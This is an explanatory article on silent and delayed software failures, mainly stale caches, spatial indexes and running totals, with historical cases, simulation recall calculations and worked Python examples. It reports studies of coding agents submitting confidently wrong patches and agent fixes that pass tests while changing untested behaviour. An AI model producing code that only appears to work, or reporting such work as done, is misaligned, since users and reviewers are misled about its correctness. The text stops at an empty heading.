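# Silent and delayed failures in AI-generated code

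## What a silent failure is and how it can be delayed

A silent failure in software is a wrong result, or a gradual worsening of behaviour, that occurs without a crash, an error message or a failed check. A delayed failure appears only after time has passed or data has changed, so the first results are correct. The two often occur together. For example, a program might give correct answers when its author tests it and wrong ones a month later, without ever showing an error.

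Such failures are as old as programming, but they matter more now because AI models write a great deal of code, and much of it runs and looks right straight away. According to *AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-generated code, engineers who work with these tools begin to notice that the code compiles, the tests pass and the function returns a value, but when something breaks underneath, the system carries on in a degraded state that its output does not reveal. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) counted one variety of silent failure in 1,030 valid runs in which AI systems repaired code from two security-focused datasets. It confirmed 170 cases, about one for every six runs.

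### From fault to failure

Programmers use the word "bug" for the mistake in the code, the bad data it produces and the wrong result the user sees. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the standard reference on these terms and gives each its own name. A *fault* is the cause, which in software means a wrong or missing line. An *error* is the part of the program's internal state that the fault has made wrong. A *failure* is the event in which the error reaches the program's external behaviour and makes it depart from what it should be. A fault is *dormant* until some input or condition activates it, and an error is *latent* until something detects it.

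Five lines of Python are enough to pull the three apart:

```python
prices = {"tea": 3, "rice": 5}
dearest = max(prices, key=prices.get)   # "rice"
prices["rice"] = 6
prices["tea"] = 9
print(dearest)                          # prints "rice"
```

The program stores the name of the most expensive item in `dearest` so that it need not search the whole list every time. Its fault is that no line recomputes `dearest` after a price changes. That fault exists from the moment someone writes the program, but line 3 does no harm because rice is still the most expensive item after the change. Line 4 activates the fault. Tea now costs 9 and is the most expensive item, but the stored answer is still "rice", so the internal state contains an error. The failure occurs only when line 5 prints that answer, so if line 5 ran a week later, the failure would be delayed by a week. No message accompanies the failure,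 because "rice" is a valid string and a real item in the shop.

An error can also disappear before anyone notices it. If the shop cuts the price of tea back to 3 before line 5 runs, the stored answer happens to be right again. Avižienis and colleagues note more generally that a program may never use the wrong part of its state, or may overwrite it before using it. Errors can also spread. Suppose a second part of the program reads `dearest` to choose the item for the front page, and a third part bills the supplier for the placement. The first thing anyone sees is then a wrong invoice, two steps away from the missing line, and whoever investigates will probably start with the billing code.

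In the taxonomy, "silent failure" means that a system delivers no output at all, like a server that has stopped answering. The failures that worry people about AI-generated code do deliver output, so the taxonomy's term for them is "unsignaled failure", which means that the service is wrong and the user gets no warning.

### Three courses in time

How long the gap between fault and visible failure lasts, and what happens during it, decides which precautions have a chance of working.

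Some programs are right at first and then get steadily less accurate, like a wall clock that loses two seconds a day and is a minute slow after a month. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, this kind of drift caused an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to fail to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the inquiry by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the computer's arithmetic. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into a real number using 24-bit registers. One tenth has no finite expansion in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so each conversion was slightly inaccurate, and the error grew with the count. GAO gave the following figures.

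| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the radar's search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot radar's search area shifts steadily, by about 7 metres for each hour the system runs, but the radar still finds its target while the shift is small. Army officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the search area had shifted by half, which happens after roughly 20 hours. The designers had expected the Patriot to run for only a few hours in one place, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. In a three-hour trial, the search area would have shifted by only some 20 metres and the system would still have worked.

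Israeli commanders had already noticed the problem. They had attached data recorders to their Patriots and found a 20 percent shift after eight hours, and the US Army received their data two weeks before the attack. American commanders did not use such recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. On 21 February the Army warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack. Engineers call this kind of decline *software aging*, and Avižienis and colleagues list accumulated round-off among its causes, along with memory leaks and files that a program locks and never releases.

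Other programs are wrong from the first run and nobody notices. A common example is a spreadsheet formula that stops a few rows short of the end of the column. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which argued that growth drops sharply in countries whose public debt exceeds 90 percent of their gross domestic product. Advocates of austerity relied on it. Three years later, researchers at the University of Massachusetts found that the paper's spreadsheet had left out a handful of critical data points (Retraction Watch, *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error*, 2013). In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) put average growth in the high-debt countries at 2.2 percent a year, against the published −0.1 percent. The spreadsheet error explains only part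 of that gap; the three also objected to the choice of data and to how the original paper weighted it.

The error could last because both numbers look like growth rates. Strictly speaking, this failure was silent but not delayed, since the first result was already wrong and only the discovery came late. Running the spreadsheet again, or for longer, would have produced −0.1 every time, so finding the error took people who were willing to redo the calculation.

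The remaining programs work correctly until a rare condition occurs. On 29 February 2024, self-service fuel pumps across New Zealand stopped taking payments for about 14 hours. RNZ's *Finding issue behind petrol station leap day glitch took some 'head scratching'* (2024) reports that the supplier, Invenco, whose software runs at about 1,200 sites, had gone 15 years without trouble on a leap day. A software upgrade had introduced the fault. RNZ describes the upgrade as recent, while UPI's *Leap Year glitch shuts down gas pumps across New Zealand* (2024) dates it to the early days of the COVID-19 pandemic. If UPI is right, the faulty code handled payments correctly for well over three years before it failed. Drivers noticed the failure because the pumps stopped working. It would have been silent if the pumps had kept working and recorded every sale on 29 February under 1 March.

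### Derived state

The stored answer in the price example is *derived state*, which is stored data that a program has computed from other data. Other examples are an index, a running total and a cache (a saved copy of an answer that was slow to produce). If B is the underlying data, f the computation and D the stored result, then D = f(B) when the program stores D. If B later changes so that D ≠ f(B), D is *stale*. Staleness doesn't depend on age, so a ten-year-old index of a book that nobody has revised is still fresh. Nor does every change to B make D stale. `dearest` was still correct after one price change and became stale at the next.

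Kleppmann (2015), in *Turning the database inside-out with Apache Samza*, points out that database indexes and application caches are fundamentally the same thing, redundant copies that exist for speed and that a program can rebuild from the original. Once a programmer creates an index, the database updates it whenever the table changes, often within the same transaction, so that no reader sees one change without the other. A cache added by hand instead relies on the application's own code to work out which entries each change affects. Kleppmann calls such logic brittle, and adds that two processes writing at once may update the database in one order and the cache in the other, leaving the two inconsistent.

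A hand-kept copy must therefore be refreshed at every *write path*, which is any place in the program that changes the underlying data. If a program has ten write paths and refreshes the copy at only nine, it is correct until someone uses the tenth. It can then fail suddenly, as the price list does, or gradually. For example, a simulation that looks up its objects by position, but never refreshes that index after they move, becomes less accurate with each step. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University that built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools, describes a small example from generated code. When a user drags one task below another in a to-do list, the agent updates part of the stored state but does not reconcile the rest, so the list ends up in the wrong order.

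### Who or what could notice

Testing is usually the first defence against silent failures. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, part of a standard guide for software engineers, defines testing as checking that a program behaves as expected on a finite set of cases, selected from a usually infinite range of possible executions. Those cases can miss a failure that occurs only at hour 20 or on a leap day.

A test also needs a way to judge the outcome of running a case, which software researchers call an *oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. It may be a known right answer, a formal specification, an earlier version of the program or a person who knows the field, and it need not cover every case. The kind that takes the least effort, which the paper calls implicit, requires no knowledge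 of what the program is for, because it looks for obvious trouble such as a crash. By definition, an implicit oracle does not detect a silent failure.

In the price example, a test that expects `dearest` to be "rice" passes after line 2 and again after line 3. A different sort of check does better:

```python
assert prices[dearest] == max(prices.values())
```

This line checks an *invariant*, a condition that must hold at every step of a correct program. It doesn't refer to any particular item. Placed after line 4, it stops the program immediately, while the error is still latent and before anyone has read a wrong answer. However, it repeats the search that the stored copy was meant to avoid.

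In *code review*, a colleague reads a proposed change before it joins the program and asks for corrections. The reviewer usually sees the lines that changed, and a missing refresh is not among them.

A *coding agent* now often writes the change. This is an AI model that reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps, using the results of one step to choose the next. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave each agent a bug report and a copy of a real software project in an isolated container. The agent worked through a command line for up to 250 steps and could then submit a patch, a set of changes to the code. Mehta calls a task a "silent semantic failure" when an agent submits a patch in all five of its runs and every patch is wrong. An operator who checks only whether the agent finished would miss these failures, but the project's tests expose them, so they are easier to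 catch than a wrong patch that passes the tests.

None of these defects is unique to AI-generated code. People wrote the Patriot's clock conversion and the economists' spreadsheet, and neither produced any red text. DAPLab's contrast between traditional bugs, which show up as crashes and red text, and the silent bugs of AI-built applications is therefore too simple as a general statement. *AIRA* claims more carefully that human developers do not produce quiet failures at the same rate or in the same form. Only counts of such failures in both human-written and AI-generated code can settle that.

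We therefore need to know how often generated code has these defects, compared with code that people write, and who notices them. The Patriot drift was found because Israeli crews kept recordings, and the spreadsheet error was found because three economists repeated the work. Someone who builds an application by describing it to an agent may have neither a recording nor a second calculation and, as DAPLab observes, need not read the code at all.

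## A simulation whose spatial index is never refreshed

Derived state can go stale in almost any program. A simulation with an outdated index of positions is a useful example because we can calculate the share of results lost at each step with simple algebra.

In many simulations, objects affect only what is close to them. Grains of sand push on the grains they touch, and birds in a flock steer by the birds around them. At each step, the program must find every object's *neighbours*, the objects within some interaction radius. The simplest method is to measure the distance between every pair. N objects make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the work grows roughly as N². With 100 objects, each step needs 4,950 measurements, and with 50,000 it needs about 1.25 billion.

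A *spatial index* avoids most of this work by sorting the objects by place beforehand. The simplest kind is a grid. *A Physics-Based Continuum Model for Versatile, Scalable, and Fast Terramechanics Simulation* (2025), a paper on simulating soil, describes a three-dimensional version. The program assigns each particle to a cell, which takes time proportional to N, and sorts the particles by cell. For each particle, it then searches only the block of 27 cells centred on the particle's own, three along each axis. If the cells are at least as wide as the interaction radius, this block contains every neighbour. The block has nine cells in two dimensions and three in one. Other programs use trees, which divide crowded regions more finely than empty ones.

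A particle's cell is derived state, since the program computes it from the particle's position. The following sketch in Python computes it once:

```python
grid = Grid(cell=h)
for p in particles:
    grid.insert(p)                       # cell computed from p.x at step 0

for step in range(n_steps):
    for p in particles:
        near = [q for q in grid.three_cells(p.x)
                if q is not p and dist(p, q) <= h]
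        p.force = total_force(p, near)
    for p in particles:
        p.move(dt)                       # changes p.x; grid stays as it was
```

The code is missing a final line that would put each particle into its new cell. The first step is correct, but later steps miss some neighbours. Every neighbour that a query does return is real, because `dist` uses current positions, so inspecting the returned list won't reveal the error. The natural measure is therefore *recall*, the share of an object's true neighbours that a query returns.

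### How fast recall falls

In this example, 100 particles move along a line of length 100 whose ends join, so a particle that leaves at one end comes back at the other. The cell size and the interaction radius are both h = 5, so there are 20 cells. The particles start at random positions and move 0.05 per step, half to the left and half to the right, with forces too weak to change their speeds noticeably. Each particle has about 10 true neighbours, which gives about 1,000 neighbour pairs, counting each pair twice, once from each particle.

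Now consider a single query. The searching particle is at distance u from the left edge of its cell, where u lies between 0 and h. One of its neighbours is at distance r from it, where r lies between −h and h. Suppose this neighbour has moved to the right by d since step 0. Measured from the same edge, it started at u + r − d, and the grid still has it there. The query searches from −h to 2h, so it misses the neighbour if u + r − d < −h, or equivalently if

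u + (r + h) < d.

The first term is equally likely to be anything from 0 to h, and the second anything from 0 to 2h. All possible cases therefore fill a rectangle of area 2h², and the missed ones are the corner where the two terms add up to less than d. As long as d is at most h, that corner is a triangle of area d²/2, which is d²/(4h²) of the rectangle. For larger d the triangle runs into the sides of the rectangle and the formula changes:

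| Distance moved | Recall |
|---|---|
| d from 0 to h | 1 − d²/(4h²) |
| d from h to 2h | (2.5h − d)/(2h) |
| d from 2h to 3h | (3 − d/h)²/4 |

A neighbour that has moved left gives the same result by symmetry. The searching particle's own movement makes no difference, because its query starts from where it is now. With h = 5 and a speed of 0.05, the formulas give these values:

| Step | Distance moved | Recall | Pairs missing, of 1,000 |
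|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 99.9975% | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 99.75% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 93.75% | 62.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 75% | 250 |
| 150 | 7.5 | 50% | 500 |
| 200 | 10 | 25% | 750 |
| 250 | 12.5 | 6.25% | 937.5 |
| 300 | 15 | 0% | 1,000 |

Recall falls slowly at first because a query misses a neighbour only if the neighbour has crossed a cell boundary and the searching particle is in a narrow strip at the far end of the neighbour's range. By step 10, about ten of the 100 particles have crossed a boundary. For each of them, the strip is 0.25 wide on average and so contains a quarter of a particle, which gives the 2.5 missing pairs. The number of crossings and the width of the strip both grow in proportion to d, so the loss grows as d². A ten-step trial loses one neighbour in 400, which no one watching the particles on a screen would notice. Between steps 100 and 200, recall drops by half a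 percentage point per step.

After step 300, recall depends on the particles' speeds. If the speeds are exactly equal, recall stays at zero for a long while, then climbs back to 100 percent at step 2,000, when every particle has gone once round the line and returned to its original cell. If the speeds are mixed, a particle's original cell eventually becomes unrelated to its current position. The chance that it is one of the three cells searched is then 3h/100, so recall settles near 15 percent. In a square box with sides of 100 it settles near 9h²/100², or 2.25 percent, and in a cube near 0.34 percent. The particles still interact occasionally, and the result can look like a system with weak forces, which a user might well respond to by increasing the forces.

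The length of the delay depends on d/h, not on the number of steps. If objects in a game crossed a fifth of a cell per step, recall would fall to 75 percent after five steps, and somebody would probably notice.

The fault can go unnoticed for much longer in a flock. If the query also takes the searching particle's cell from the grid instead of computing it from the current position, both particles' cells are out of date, and recall depends on how far the two have moved relative to each other. Particles flying in formation don't move relative to each other, so recall stays at 100 percent for as long as the formation holds, even though every entry in the grid is wrong. The query starts to miss neighbours when the flock turns or meets another one. In the one-dimensional example, pairs travelling in the same direction would keep full recall, while recall for pairs travelling in opposite directions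 would be down to 25 percent by step 100.

### The same mistake with a library index

Many programs take their index from a library. SciPy, the main Python library for scientific computing, has a k-d tree, which repeatedly splits a set of points in two, along one axis at a time. According to SciPy's *KDTree* documentation, the tree does not copy the array of points unless it has to, and modifying the data afterwards "may lead to data corruption or incorrect answers".

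Setting `copy_data=True` makes the tree keep its own copy of the positions. This prevents the corruption, but the tree still becomes out of date because the copy contains the positions from step 0. The documented methods all search the tree or count pairs in it, and none moves a point, so a simulation has to build a new tree after the points move.

Which wrong answer the user gets depends on how the Python code updates the positions, and the two common ways look interchangeable in a code review. The statement `pos += v * dt` overwrites the array in place, so if the tree made no copy, it now combines old dividing lines with new coordinates. `pos = pos + v * dt` creates a new array and leaves the tree with the old one.

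### Indexes that a program refreshes badly

An attempted repair can do more harm than the original fault, at least at first. Suppose a programmer notices the missing line and inserts each particle into its new cell whenever it crosses a boundary, but forgets to remove it from the old cell. Queries no longer miss neighbours, but they return some of them twice. At step 10, ten particles have entries in two cells, and searches from nearly all their neighbours cover both, so the program counts 9.75 percent of the pairs twice. Forces are then almost a tenth too strong, whereas the original fault had lost only 0.25 percent by that step.

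One documented case of such duplicates involves BioDynaMo, a simulation platform that can cache the neighbours it has found. *Fix neighbor cache not being cleared when search radius increases* (atharrva01, 2026) reports that a search with a larger radius than before added its results to the cache without clearing the old ones. The program could then process the same neighbour several times and double-count its force. Nothing crashed, and results could differ depending on whether the user had switched caching on. The proposed fix is a single call that empties the cache first.

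Queries can miss neighbours even when the grid is up to date, if the search radius R grows larger than the cell width h. A block of three cells is only guaranteed to reach one cell width to either side of the searching particle. If someone raises R from 5 to 7.5 and leaves the cells at 5, queries miss 8.3 percent of the neighbours, and with R = 10 they miss 25 percent. (For R between h and 2h, the missing share is (R − h)²/(2hR).) This failure is delayed only if the radius grows during the run, for example because the simulated objects grow. HOOMD-blue's *nlist*, part of the manual for a program that simulates particles, describes a guard against a related mistake. When several forces share one list of neighbours, the program searches as far as the longest-range force requires.

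More often, the refresh works but some code changes an object without triggering it. PyBulletFleet, a simulator for fleets of robots, updates its grid only for objects that have moved. If ten of 1,000 objects move, it computes ten bounding boxes instead of 1,000. The grid stays correct only if every move is recorded. PyBulletFleet's *Collision Detection Broad-Phase Details* explains that the simulator's own functions for moving a robot arm refresh the arm's entry in the grid. A script can also move the joints directly through PyBullet, the underlying physics library, but it must then call `notify_geometry_changed` itself. Without that call, an arm could reach through a box while the grid still recorded the arm as folded at the robot's side.

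The game engine Unity allows this kind of error by default. A script can change an object's position directly, but the physics system keeps its own copy and does not update it immediately. A physics query later in the same frame may therefore use the old position unless the script first calls `Physics.SyncTransforms`. One user filed a bug report after a ray aimed at an object that had just moved hit nothing. The resolution note in Unity's *raycastall returns 0 hits when raycasting to a gameobject* attributes this to the delayed update and recommends calling `Physics.SyncTransforms`.

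The closest match to the simulation at the start of this section is a bug in CellListMap, a Julia package that uses a grid to find nearby particles. In the forum thread *Using CellListMap.jl within Agents.jl framework*, a user was simulating bacteria moving among fixed obstacles. The user built the grid once and then called the package's update function at every step, which made the simulation run twice as fast as it did with a new grid each time. The grid was correct at the first step because the constructor had just built it. After that, the update function worked when there were more obstacles than bacteria but left the grid unchanged when there were fewer.

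An early reply asked for the error's stack trace, the record of function calls that Python or Julia prints after a crash. A trace would not have helped, because the problem was a list that stayed the same. The user narrowed the bug down to the update function, and the package's author then found it. The author released the fix in version 0.7.18 and added unit tests in the next version. A test with one fixed ratio of obstacles to bacteria could have passed indefinitely despite the bug.

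Some programs refresh the index often enough but at the wrong moment. Gilbert's code in *Flocking with spatial hashing* builds a new grid every frame, then goes through the birds one at a time, looking up each bird's neighbours and updating that bird before going on to the next. When the code reaches the last bird, nearly all the others have moved since the grid was built. The grid is never out of date by more than one step's movement, which at the speeds of the one-dimensional example would mean missing at most one neighbour in 40,000.

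The order in which the birds are updated matters more. Birds updated early react to the flock's old positions and those updated late react to the new ones, so shuffling the list changes the outcome. Red Blob Games, a site with tutorials on game programming, criticizes a popular particle simulation for this, saying that the practice is acceptable with small time steps but that this simulation uses large ones. The usual fix is to compute all the moves first and then apply them together. PyBulletFleet does this, and refreshes its grid before it checks for collisions. However, PyBulletFleet's *Two-Phase Step* warns that a plug-in that reads a position from the physics library during the first phase still gets the one from the previous step.

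If a deleted object's entry stays in the index, queries can still find it. In a program for building molecules, the index queued its updates and labelled each one with the memory address of its atom. *Changeset f3eb6a for doc* (Heber, 2021) reports that if the program deleted an atom and a new atom was then stored at the same address, the two updates collided and the program stopped with an assertion failure. Without the assertion, the program would have kept running with a wrong entry in the index. Heber's fix makes the index carry out deletions immediately.

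Objects can also move outside the region an index covers. The forum post *janky boids* describes a flocking demo in which simulated birds stopped flocking once they left the grid. The demo's maker was fairly sure how to fix this but didn't, because it looked pretty.

### Stale on purpose

Molecular dynamics programs, which simulate the motion of atoms, deliberately let their indexes go stale, with a safety margin that makes this harmless. *Neighbor lists*, from the manual of the widely used program LAMMPS, describes the method. Atoms exert short-range forces on each other up to a cutoff distance R. The program lists all pairs closer than R + s, where s is a margin called the *skin*. It reuses this list for many steps and typically builds a new one as soon as any atom has moved a distance of s/2.

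An out-of-date list still includes every interacting pair as long as no atom has moved more than half the skin, s/2, since the program built the list. Any pair left off the list was more than R + s apart at that time. Since each atom has moved at most s/2, the distance between them has shrunk by at most s, even if they moved straight toward each other. They are therefore still more than R apart and exert no force on each other.

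The halving is needed because both atoms can move. In the one-dimensional example, only the candidates' positions are old, so each candidate can move the full margin. Widening the cells from 5 to 6.25, which gives 16 cells, makes the margin 1.25. A particle moving at 0.05 per step needs 25 steps to cover that distance, so rebuilding the grid every 25 steps would keep recall at exactly 100 percent.

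A margin makes the simulation much faster. In sample output from HOOMD-blue's *How to choose the neighbor list buffer distance*, a simulation with no margin rebuilds its list 1,001 times and runs at 212 steps per second. With a margin of 0.05, it rebuilds the list 197 times and runs at 584 steps per second, and with a margin of 0.1, it reaches 839. By default, HOOMD-blue checks the distances at every step, and with that setting the size of the margin affects speed but not correctness.

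The guarantee no longer holds if the program checks too rarely. LAMMPS's *neigh_modify command* lists the relevant settings. Users can make the program wait a number of steps before it considers a new list, or skip the distance check and rebuild at fixed intervals. They can also choose `once yes`, which builds the list only at the start of a run, except when a rebuild is forced, for example after atoms are created or deleted. This is the same behavior as the fault at the start of this section, but chosen deliberately. The manual gives a cold crystal as an example of its proper use, since the atoms there hardly move. For anything else, it warns that interacting pairs may be missing and the forces therefore wrong.

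LAMMPS also counts the times this may have happened. If the program waits ten steps before its first check and then finds that an atom has already moved half the skin, the atom may have moved that far several steps earlier, and some forces may have been missing since then. LAMMPS's *Screen and logfile output* calls a rebuild triggered at the first check a "dangerous build", and the program prints the total at the end of the run. Few programs report their own possible silent failures this way, but the user still has to know what the number means.

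Bahman, in *Inquiry Regarding "Dangerous Builds" in Neighbor List Diagnostics*, asked about a simulation of 2.9 million atoms in which 2,459 of 217,279 neighbor list builds were flagged as dangerous. The simulation ran smoothly and without warnings, and a computed property of the material agreed between the parallel and serial versions. This didn't reassure the experts who replied. One pointed out that even simulations with very bad settings can run without warnings, and that if all the runs used too large a time step, they could all be wrong in the same way. Bahman had already chosen the strictest checking, so atoms must have been covering half the skin in a single step. Cutting the time step from 5 to 1 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) reduced the number of dangerous builds to one. This doesn't prove that the original results were wrong, because the criterion is cautious.

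GROMACS, another widely used program, provides better evidence of damage. It does not apply the half-skin rule because, with millions of particles, some particle is nearly always fast enough to trigger a rebuild, and the program would eventually have to rebuild at every step. Instead, it sets the margin and the rebuild interval to keep the expected energy error below a tolerance, although it will occasionally miss a pair.

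Kim, Fábián and Hummer (2023), in *Neighbor List Artifacts in Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, simulated a membrane of 33,282 lipid molecules in water. They first used the program's default settings, which renewed the neighbor list every 25 steps. Over 350 nanoseconds of simulated time, the box around the membrane shrank from 104.0 to 97.1 nanometres in width and grew from 78.1 to 89.7 nanometres in height, and the membrane crumpled into folds. When they renewed the list at every step, the membrane stayed flat.

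The few missing interactions were mostly attractions in this model of water, so the computed pressure came out too high. The program's pressure control responded by resizing the box. Because the error differed slightly between the vertical and horizontal directions, the box also changed shape, and the small distortions accumulated. Here the list was never more than 25 steps old, and the failure still took hundreds of nanoseconds to show.

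The output settings could hide the problem. Kim and colleagues explain that if the program computes the pressure only at multiples of the list interval, it always does so immediately after a refresh, when no pair is missing. More generally, a check on derived state will miss stale data if it runs only right after each refresh. They also mention earlier studies that had held large membranes flat with artificial restraints, and suspect that the same fault had made the restraints necessary.

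Sources disagree somewhat about how far the problem extends. In a forum thread opened by Sanjay (2023), a GROMACS developer replied that the pressure controls themselves are correct and that the wrong pressures occur only in systems with very weak or no electrostatic forces. Kim and colleagues did find pressure errors in a water model with electrostatic forces, but they too expect minimal effects in most simulations that represent every atom. *Nonuniversal impact of cholesterol on membranes mobility, curvature sensing and elasticity* separately reports artificial deformations in simplified membrane systems wider than 50 nanometres with the standard list settings, although the same deformations appeared with the default settings of another algorithm. Safer settings can reduce the program's speed by up to about 30 percent, according to Kim and colleagues.

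### Comparing queries with brute force

The simplest repair for the original program is to build a new grid at every step. Shiffman, whose programming tutorials many beginners follow, does the same with a tree in a short particle demo. In each frame, the program starts with an empty tree, moves each particle before inserting it, and queries the tree only after inserting all the particles. Building a grid takes time proportional to N, so the program remains much faster than one that compares all pairs. Programs that need to rebuild less often can use existing functions that test whether a rebuild is due, such as those in NVIDIA's *Neighbor List Rebuild Detection Example*.

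To find out whether an existing index works, we can use the slow method as an oracle:

```python
def audit(grid, particles, h):
    for p in particles:
        found = sorted(q.id for q in grid.three_cells(p.x)
                       if dist(p, q) <= h)
        truth = sorted(q.id for q in particles
                       if dist(p, q) <= h)
        assert found == truth, (p.id, found, truth)
```

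The comparison uses sorted lists because sets would drop the duplicates that come from inserting without removing. Both lists use the same `dist`, so the check won't raise false alarms about particles at the edge of the radius, but it also won't detect a mistake in `dist`.

Whether the audit detects the fault depends on when it runs. At step 0 it passes, since the grid is fresh. At step 10 about 2.5 of the 1,000 neighbour pairs are missing, and the audit has roughly an 85 percent chance of finding at least one. The chance would be 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92 percent, if the misses were independent, but they cluster because several particles can miss the same neighbour. By step 20 about ten pairs are missing and the audit is almost certain to detect the fault. Checking a single particle at step 10 would reveal the fault only about 2.5 percent of the time.

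Comparing all pairs is impractical in a large simulation, but the audit can check a sample. With a million particles, comparing 100 of them with all the others takes about 100 million distance measurements, against 500 billion for every pair. A sample of that size would still easily find the fault once recall had fallen by a few percent. The audit should also run after each kind of event that moves, adds or removes objects, since a fault in one write path may affect very few objects.

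If the grid should always be fresh, a faster and more sensitive check is to recompute each particle's cell from its position and compare it with the stored one, which takes only N operations. At step 10, about ten particles are in the wrong cell, so this check almost always catches the error, even though only 2.5 pairs are missing. It isn't suitable for an index with a safety margin, where the stored cells are supposed to lag behind.

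Comparing a whole run that uses the index with one that doesn't is less reliable, because two correct runs can disagree. According to LAMMPS, rebuilding a list changes the order in which the program adds up the forces. Computers round after each addition, so a different order gives slightly different sums and, after a while, a different trajectory. Comparing neighbour lists for a single frozen moment avoids this problem. LAMMPS can build its lists by comparing all pairs, a method intended for small and sparse systems, and these lists could serve as the reference.

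### What is known about AI-written simulations

No study appears to have measured how often AI-generated code fails to refresh a spatial index, and none of the reports above attributes its fault to an AI model. So there is good evidence that this mistake occurs in real software and that experienced people overlook it, but none on whether AI-generated code has it more or less often than human-written code.

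AI models do write programs of this type. *A Little Physics Sandbox* describes one built almost entirely with a language model over a couple of months of spare evenings, which simulates fluids, colliding bodies and gravity between many particles. The page reports no defects and shows short clips of the results. Clips can show that the motion looks plausible, but the table above indicates that they would reveal little about missing neighbours.

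*Vibe-coding a particle solver* (2026) describes using ChatGPT to write a C++ program that simulates a cloud of particles sinking through a thick liquid. For 2,000 particles, comparing all pairs was fast enough. For 50,000, the author asked for the Barnes–Hut method, which sorts the particles into a tree and treats each distant group as a single object, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of particles. The first version "didn't work at all", and getting an acceptable one took several rounds with unit tests and benchmarks.

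That failure was visible and did not come from a stale index. Two circumstances made it easier to discover. The author had seen a colleague's video of the same experiment and knew that the cloud should turn into a ring and then break up. The program also already contained the slow method, so anyone could compare the tree's results with it.

*Adding New Capability in Existing Scientific Application with LLM Assistance* (Dubey and Dhruv, 2025) covers bookkeeping closer to the kind that goes wrong in a stale index. It describes an extension to Flash-X, a physics program that divides space into blocks and records which block each particle belongs to. The new method makes temporary copies of particles near a block's edge, assigns the copies to the neighbouring blocks and deletes them after use. Several language models wrote the code for making and assigning the copies, and Dubey and Dhruv tested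 each piece separately on a small mesh of 16 blocks.

Dubey and Dhruv needed many attempts to get the code they wanted. They found it extremely difficult to explain to a model where its code was wrong, and usually had to revise the prompt and start a new chat. They did best when they asked the model to describe the problem in its own words and corrected that description before any coding began. The researchers supplied the design, which specified that every particle has the correct block number at the start of a step and gets a new one after it moves. Someone who asks an AI model for "a flocking simulation that runs fast" hasn't specified this refresh, so whether the generated code includes it depends on the model.

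## Caches, totals and duplicated code that fall out of date

The simulation had one piece of derived state, the grid, and one line of code that changed the positions the grid was computed from. Most business software keeps several copies of the same data and changes that data in many places. Each write path must update every copy that depends on the data it changes, so a program with w write paths and c copies needs up to w × c updates. Adding a write path requires up to c more updates, and adding a copy requires up to w more.

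The class below holds a bookshop's stock, along with three copies computed from it: the total value, a search index and a stock count.

```python
class Shop:
    def __init__(self):
        self.books = {}                  # id -> (title, price)
        self.value = 0                   # copy 1: total value
        self.index = defaultdict(set)    # copy 2: title word -> ids
        self.count = 0                   # copy 3: number of books

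    def add(self, id, title, price):
        self.books[id] = (title, price)
        self.value += price
        for word in title.lower().split():
            self.index[word].add(id)
        self.count += 1

    def sell(self, id):
        title, price = self.books.pop(id)
        self.value -= price
        for word in title.lower().split():
            self.index[word].discard(id)
        self.count -= 1

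    def import_list(self, rows):         # added a year later
        for id, title, price in rows:
            self.books[id] = (title, price)
        self.count = len(self.books)
```

The functions `add` and `sell` each refresh all three copies. `import_list` should do the same, but it refreshes only the count. Suppose the shop has 500 books worth €4,000 and imports 40 more worth €300. The count correctly rises to 540, but the value stays at €4,000, which is 7 percent too low, and the new books don't appear in searches.

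Customers browsing the shelves then buy all 40 imported books. The index is correct again, because the entries it lacked were for those books. But `sell` has subtracted €300 that nobody added to the total, so the program values the remaining books at €3,700 instead of €4,000. The total will stay wrong until someone recalculates it from scratch, and none of the imported books remain in stock to help them find the cause.

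No error message appears because Python's `discard` does nothing when an entry is missing. If the code had used `remove` instead, the first sale of an imported book would have stopped the program.

Even a careful author will miss some updates if there are enough of them. Ten write paths that must each update three copies require 30 updates. If the author forgets each one independently with a probability of 1 percent, the chance of at least one omission is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. If every write path instead calls one shared function that refreshes all the copies, the program needs only ten calls and three updates, 13 in all, and the chance falls to about 12 percent. In the bookshop, `import_list` could have called `add` for each row.

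### Caches without invalidation

*Invalidation* means deleting a cached answer, or marking it as unusable, when the data behind it changes. It is easy to leave out, since Python can cache a function's results with a single extra line:

```python
@lru_cache
def delivery_fee(country):
    return db.fee(country)
```

The first call for each country reads the database, and later calls return the saved answer. If the shop raises its fee for France from €5 to €7, the program will normally keep charging €5 until it restarts. A programmer who restarts it every few minutes while working on it may never see an old answer. If a server runs four copies of the program, each with its own cache, French customers may pay either fee depending on which copy handles the order. A time limit on cached answers helps, but with a ten-minute limit the shop can still charge the old fee for up to ten minutes.

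Coding agents often add caches. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,262 performance problems that six agents had tried to fix in 582 public code repositories, and caching was the most common remedy. They also re-ran 30 fixes that the projects had accepted, all of which included test changes. Fourteen changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. A stale cache is only one of many possible causes of such a change, so this result doesn't show how often agents forget to invalidate a cache.

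### The Claude Code incident

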